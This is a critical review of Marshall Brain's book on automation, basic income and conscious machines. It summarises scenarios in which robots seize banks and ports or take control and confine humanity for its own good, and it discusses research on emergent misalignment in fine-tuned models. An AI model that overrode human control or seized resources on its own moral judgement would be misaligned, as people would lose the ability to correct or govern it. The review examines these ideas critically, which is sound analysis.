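Autor and Barnett disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different machines. Workers replaced by a robot that can only stock shelves are free to do something else, but a machine that can do everything also takes the new jobs. Brain's pessimism about new work fits the conscious machines at the end of his story much better than the shop robots at the beginning. The history of farming becomes less reassuring as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

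### The basic income plan

People with low wages need not be poor if they have another source of income. Brain proposes a basic income in chapter 7, *Solving the Near-term Unemployment Problem with the Basic Income*. He imagines a society of one million adults who all live alone and want to work, with no welfare or charity. It needs exactly one million jobs. If there are only 900,000, 100,000 people will use up their savings and become homeless. If automation eliminates 200,000 jobs, consumers also lose a fifth of their spending power, which hurts the businesses that still employ people.

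He then compares two ways to divide the society's pay:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay of the top 1% (10,000 people) | $10 million | $1 million |
| Average pay of the other 99% (990,000 people) | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Total payroll | $129.7 billion | $128.8 billion |

Almost everyone earns four times as much in the second scenario, and employers spend slightly less. Brain concludes that a maximum wage could pay for a much higher minimum wage without raising prices.

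The example makes this look easier than it would be. In scenario 1, the top 1 percent receive 77 percent of all pay. Brain justifies the $10 million as the average for American chief executives, but most people in the top 1 percent don't run large corporations. By his figures for the United States, the richest 20 percent of households receive 49.4 percent of income. Dividing all household income equally would therefore raise the average for the other 80 percent by 58 percent, far less than fourfold. A maximum wage also wouldn't limit dividends, and Brain expects much of the money saved by using robots to go to shareholders.

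Besides the maximum wage, he proposes three sources of money for the basic income:

- A national version of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. He suggests that the fracking boom could have started one.
- The budgets for welfare, unemployment insurance, Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, which would gradually merge into the basic income.
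- "Virtual employees", whose wages would go into a common fund.

In chapter 8, *Perpetual vacation vs welfare dormitories*, Brain suggests giving every citizen $25,000 a year. For the 319 million people he counts, that would cost about $8 trillion, or 44 percent of the roughly $18.2 trillion that the American economy produced in 2015. The cost is more than twice what the federal government spent that year. Leaving out the 74 million people under 18 would reduce it to $6.1 trillion. If children received the full amount, a family of four would get $100,000, well above the median household income of about $56,500.

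The gross cost of a basic income overstates the burden, because many people would pay for their own through higher taxes. Someone whose taxes rise by $25,000 and who receives $25,000 is no worse off. The net cost falls on those whose taxes rise by more than they receive, and it would be easier to bear if robots greatly increased output, as Brain expects.

Even so, his funding sources are too small to start the basic income early at that level. Alaska's dividend in 2015 was $2,072, about a twelfth of his target. A national fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need $200 trillion, or about 11 years of American output, to meet that target. The welfare budgets he would merge include Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for medical treatment, so a seriously ill person could lose more in health coverage than the basic income provides.

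### Virtual employees and the robot tax

Virtual employees are the most original part of the plan. Brain starts from Oregon and New Jersey, where the law required attendants to pump drivers' petrol. Such a law in every state could create hundreds of thousands of jobs, but nobody wants to stand outside pumping petrol in winter. He therefore suggests creating the jobs only on paper. Each petrol station would pay wages for several employees who don't exist, and the money would go into the fund for the basic income. When robots replaced real truck drivers or waitresses, employers would also keep those jobs on paper and continue paying the wages.

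In the next chapter, Brain rejects a tax on robots. He argues that nobody has taxed automation before, and asks whether a burglar alarm should be taxed because it replaces a security guard. He also objects that the government would have to distribute the money through something like the existing welfare system.

Virtual wages have the same problems. A company would have to pay for replacing a worker, which is effectively a tax on automation. Someone would have to decide whether a shop with a burglar alarm owes wages for a virtual guard. The government would also have to force companies to pay and then distribute the money. The only difference is that Brain's fund would pay everybody, whereas he assumes that robot tax revenue would go to welfare, though a government could just as easily spend it on a basic income.

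A full virtual wage would be a heavy tax on robots. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $30,000 a year and a robot costs $10,000. Automating would normally save the shop $20,000. Under Brain's plan, the shop would pay for both the robot and the virtual cashier, $40,000 in all, so keeping the human would be cheaper. Some robots would still be worth buying because they work all night or do the work of several people, but much of the automation that was supposed to fund the plan would never happen. A new shop that had never employed a cashier would also have an advantage, unless the law assigned it virtual employees too. A smaller charge, such as $10,000 per robot, would raise money and still leave the shop a reason to automate.

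If machines took all 40 million jobs on Brain's list, virtual wages of $30,000 per job would raise $1.2 trillion a year, or about $3,760 per person. All wages and salaries in the United States came to about $7.9 trillion in 2015, close to the full cost of his basic income. Virtual wages could therefore pay for the whole plan only once machines had taken nearly every job.

### Perpetual vacation or welfare dormitories

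Brain describes two possible futures, both with robots that produce everything people need. In one, the robots' owners keep the proceeds, and the government moves the unemployed into "welfare dormitories", and eventually welfare cities, where the rich don't have to see them. In the other, everyone receives a share and can go on "perpetual vacation". He expects many people to use the freedom to write, invent and start businesses, much as volunteers built the Linux operating system in their spare time. He also thinks a guaranteed income would keep consumer spending steady and make recessions less likely.

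The nonprofit OpenResearch has tested part of this. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that people who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Most of the extra time went to leisure. Those who received $1,000 showed more interest in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear increase in the number who did.

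These results are evidence against the fear that people will stop working once they receive free money, but they give only weak support to Brain's hope for a surge of invention. The payments were less than half of what he proposed, and the recipients knew they would end. Most recipients kept jobs that Brain expects to disappear. Because donors paid for the trial, it couldn't show how people would respond to the taxes needed for a national scheme. It also couldn't show what would happen to rents and prices if everyone received the money at once.

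## Machine morality, the fate of humans and the absence of aliens

Brain's forecast that machines will take control starts from a moral judgement about people. In *The Origin and State of the First Intelligent Species*, his alien visitors compare notes after interviewing humans. One met a human who called life sacred on a day when 30,000 children died of preventable causes. Another heard people praise love and peace while they spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on war. The aliens notice that people can achieve remarkable things together, but find no common goals or sense of fairness across the species.

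The aliens essentially accuse people of hypocrisy, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint based on alien values. But they consider only a single moment. Brain uses the number of children who die each day to show people's indifference, yet people had more than halved that number by 2015. UN agencies estimated that about 16,000 children under five died each day that year, down from about 35,000 in 1990.

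In chapter 2, conscious machines reach the same verdict and act on it. Brain writes that their "only intelligent response" will be to constrain people or shut down their activities, so that the damage stops and the machines can repair the planet. This doesn't follow from the verdict alone, because a machine could agree that people behave appallingly and do nothing because it didn't care. Brain leaves the machines' motives to chapter 9.

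### Asimov's robots

Brain begins *The Three Laws and the Rise of Robotic Morality* with the three laws the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his robots. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

Brain imagines a household robot that sees a newspaper headline about millions of people dying of AIDS in Africa. If it goes on cleaning, it breaks the First Law by allowing them to come to harm. It contacts the other robots, and together they seize banks, drug factories and ports to distribute medicine and food. They then take over more of the economy, because the resources that go into business jets for billionaires could feed the hungry. The scenario shows how obeying a rule meant to protect people can require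 a revolution. But Brain doesn't address the fact that an army of robots could hardly seize a port without injuring anyone, which the First Law also forbids.

Brain finds it strange that Asimov "never seemed to write a story" about what the laws would really lead to, but Asimov did so in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In it, huge computers called the Machines run the world economy. Small problems appear, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a mercury mine producing too little, and the world's leader suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors to ease their opponents out of powerful jobs. They have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity, and she says they already have "the absolute control of our economy".

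Asimov also dealt with conflicting harms. His Machines harm a person only slightly, and only to protect a greater number, so a man who loses his factory gets another job. Calvin admits that she doesn't know what is best for humanity, which might be a farming society, a caste system or anarchy. Brain's robots have no such doubts, and ask why anyone should receive more than anyone else and why nations should exist.

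### Why Brain expects the machines to be good

The second intelligent species won't have Asimov's laws built in. Brain expects it to work out its own ethics, for these reasons:

1. The machines will have access to everything people know, including law, philosophy and history, and will discover the rest.
2. They will be free from emotion, bias, greed and envy.
3. Logic leads from complete knowledge to ethics.
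4. Machines will follow their ethical conclusions, which people often don't.

Brain concludes that all superintelligent machines will independently reach the same benign ethics. This is a claim of moral convergence, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent and informed minds agree about right and wrong.

As evidence that logic leads to ethics, Brain quotes the openings of the United States Constitution and the Declaration of Independence. He thinks they aim at good because this is "the logical conclusion that intelligence reaches", even if people fail to live up to it. But the original Constitution protected slavery. It counted three-fifths of the slaves when allotting seats in Congress and stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Under the Declaration, governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed, but nobody would have consented to rule by the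 machines.

Brain explains human failure with a story in which a cruise ship capsizes and 1,000 people reach an island. Most of them get along, but eventually somebody commits a rape, a murder or a theft, so the islanders agree on rules and elect a sheriff. The sheriff then recruits enough deputies to enslave everyone else and has a luxurious house built. Brain thinks people know what is right, but greed and the desire for power keep them from doing it.

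The story undercuts Brain's argument, because the sheriff knows as much about right and wrong as the other islanders and differs from them in what he wants. More knowledge wouldn't have made him a better man. Likewise, a machine would have to want the right things as well as know what they are. Once it controlled the planet, nobody could overthrow it.

### What the machines would do with people

Brain considers seven possible fates for humanity:

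| What the machines might do | Brain's view |
|---|---|
| Turn all matter in the universe into robots | Destructive and pointless |
| Enslave people | Pointless, because robots do everything better |
| Kill everyone and let nature recover | As evil as killing anything else |
| Keep people in reserves, like chimpanzees | Possible |
| Connect each brain to a simulated world of maximum pleasure | Possible; people would age and die naturally |
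| Upload people's minds | Possible; people would live indefinitely |
| House people in dense, luxurious zones | Possible, if robots curb crime and violence |

At the population density of New York, he calculates, the zones would cover an area the size of Texas.

With people contained and wildlife recovering, the machines would complete their knowledge of the universe and make enough copies of themselves to survive an asteroid strike. Then they would go silent and inactive, a state Brain calls quiescence. He argues that a machine that knows everything has nothing left to do and would gain nothing even from creating new universes.

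Looking after people and wildlife is never finished. Simulated worlds need power and repairs, and robots that prevent crime in a city have to keep watching it. In about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life, and the machines would have to step in. They could stay inactive only if they stopped caring about the Earth's inhabitants or had none left to care for.

Two of the humane options could leave no humans. In the simulated worlds, people affect no one else. If they have no real children and die naturally, the species ends within about a century. Uploading everyone would also end humanity as a biological species. Either outcome would reconcile the "Now extinct" footnote in chapter 2 with the claim in chapter 9 that killing everyone would be evil, though Brain doesn't make the connection.

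Brain's comparison of people to cockroaches is harder to reconcile with chapter 9. It implies that smarter machines will care less about people, but chapter 9 claims that greater intelligence brings better ethics and that killing anything is wrong, which would presumably protect cockroaches too. The two are consistent only if the comparison is about ability, and then it doesn't predict how the machines will treat us. Their ethics matter a lot, because a machine that wants to restore nature has a practical reason to remove people. Brain himself calls the recovery of wildlife in places that people have left, such as the zone between North and South Korea, "spectacular".

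### Whether intelligence determines goals

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can't give anyone a goal. You can use reason to work out that an umbrella will keep you dry, but it gives you no motive to carry one unless you want to be dry. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

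Brain rules out the bad outcomes by asking what their point would be. But whether an action has a point depends on the actor's goals, and a machine that wanted as many robots as possible would have a reason to fill the universe with them. A machine with no desires would have no reason either to conquer people or to rescue them. Brain's machines do have desires, since they want to protect wildlife, make people happy and survive. He also hopes they will be "proud" of people who reform society in time, which would require emotions that his machines are supposed to lack.

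Nick Bostrom made a similar point about AI in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to calculate the digits of pi forever. It might understand human ethics perfectly, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

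Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reply that a superintelligence should be able to discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. But to reach Brain's conclusion, they also have to show that whoever recognizes a moral truth will act on it. Many realists don't believe this, and the sheriff looks like a counterexample. Bostrom argued that his thesis could hold even if moral truths do motivate fully rational minds, because a machine could be very good at planning without being fully rational.

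Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the use of this narrow definition in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). The standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI will outgrow human control. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To outgrow human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals.

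If Müller and Cannon are right, Brain's machines could question their goals, but we still wouldn't know what the machines would decide. People reflect on their goals and still disagree, for example about whether a life of simulated pleasure would be good. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine much like Brain's simulated worlds to argue that we want more than pleasant experiences. Müller and Cannon weaken one argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but they don't show that it would be good.

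The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Brain could accept it and still expect machines that learn from human writing to adopt human ideals.

### Experiments on the values of AI models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested how easily further training changes a model's values. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and didn't warn the user. When they then asked it about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intent to deceive mattered more than the code itself.

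The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and again found the effect in GPT-4o, but they found it consistently in only 2 of 12 other models, both very large. The effect appeared late in training, and in 5 of 7 cases stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

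The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5 to 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind. This is less likely to explain the much higher rates in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), where models with narrow medical, financial or sports training gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27 to 35 percent of the time.

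In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's examples, two versions of the same model completed a sentence about what they would do to someone who betrayed their trust. The version they had trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one they had trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. Both versions had learned from the same body of text and differed only in a few thousand coding examples, so their knowledge of the world didn't determine their values. Brain's machines would know everything, and these models don't, but he still needs some reason to think that more knowledge would remove the difference.

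A second experiment found something closer to the convergence he predicts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

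P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

Larger models had preferences that were more consistent and more similar across models, but these included some that the developers presumably never intended. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became alike because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of moral truth. Larger models were also more averse to coercive power, which supports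 Brain's hope for gentle machines but not his forecast that they will take over.

Later work casts doubt on how fixed these preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed, but the exchange rate between a typical pair varied by a factor of about 2.5. One of the original study's researchers also said in an online discussion that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering, which is the direction Brain would predict.

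The preferences may not work as goals either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. AI judges preferred work done for an outcome the model liked over work done for one it disliked 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. A model can therefore express consistent preferences in a questionnaire without working to fulfil them.

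### Why there are no aliens

Brain applies moral convergence to the whole universe in his last chapter, which offers a solution to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and the lack of any sign of them. He argues as follows:

1. There are so many stars that other civilizations must exist.
2. Nobody has found any trace of them.
3. Every advanced civilization builds conscious machines that make it irrelevant.
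4. If any of these machines had copied themselves without limit, or set out to explore every planet, they would have reached us by now.
5. All of them must therefore have gone quiet.

Brain's point about self-copying machines is sound. If their number doubles every year, one robot becomes about 10³⁰ after a century. At 100 kilograms each, they would outweigh the Sun about 60 times, so they would run out of material before then. Brain estimates that they would need 100,000 to 200,000 years to consume the galaxy, which assumes ships travelling at half the speed of light or faster. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, a ship could cross the galaxy in ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

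The argument so far doesn't depend on ethics, but the conclusion that *all* the machines go quiet does. Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, objects that explaining the absence of aliens by their behaviour requires every civilization to behave alike, because a single expansionist one could spread across the galaxy. Brain answers that superintelligent machines will be "identical" wherever they arise, because they all follow the same logic. If moral convergence is false, he has no answer to the objection. The similarity between today's AI models doesn't support his claim if it comes from training on shared human text, since alien machines would have learned from something else.

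The ethics Brain expects of machines also make the absence of aliens harder to explain. He dismisses the idea that invisible robots are already here, because it would be "evil" for them to watch billions of people live in squalor without helping. By that standard, a good machine that had finished repairing its own planet should look for suffering on others, so we should expect such machines to come and help us.

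Brain treats the silence as evidence for quiescence, but it fits other explanations just as well. He lists several himself. Civilizations may destroy themselves or die in natural disasters, they may be too far apart in space or time to notice each other, or intelligence may almost never evolve. He doesn't argue against the first four. He rejects the last because of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy:

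N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

R is the rate at which stars form, f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> is the number of habitable planets for each of those stars. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those that send detectable signals. L is how long the signals last.

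Brain says however small these probabilities are, the number of stars makes other intelligent life "a certainty". This is a mathematical mistake. His lower figures of 200 billion stars per galaxy and 200 billion galaxies give 4 × 10²² stars. If the chance of a civilization arising around any one star were 1 in 10²⁴, the expected number of civilizations in the universe would be 0.04, and we would almost certainly be alone.

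Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined this uncertainty in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They drew values at random from the range of published estimates and repeated the calculation many times, instead of multiplying single best guesses. The blog Slate Star Codex explains the difference with a coin toss that creates either ten billion civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50 percent chance of none. By the blog's account, best guesses alone give a chance of less than 1 in 10³³ that we are alone in the galaxy, while including the uncertainty gives about one in three. After accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6 percent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 percent for the observable universe. Brain's certainty that aliens exist is therefore unjustified, and there may be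 no alien machines whose silence needs explaining.

Aliens could also exist without having reached us yet. Moore describes a 2021 model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humans appeared unusually early. In a typical run, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, but light from most of that territory hasn't reached us, and we would meet one in about 200 million years. The model makes it unlikely that there are many quiet civilizations like those Brain describes. For even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations could expand.
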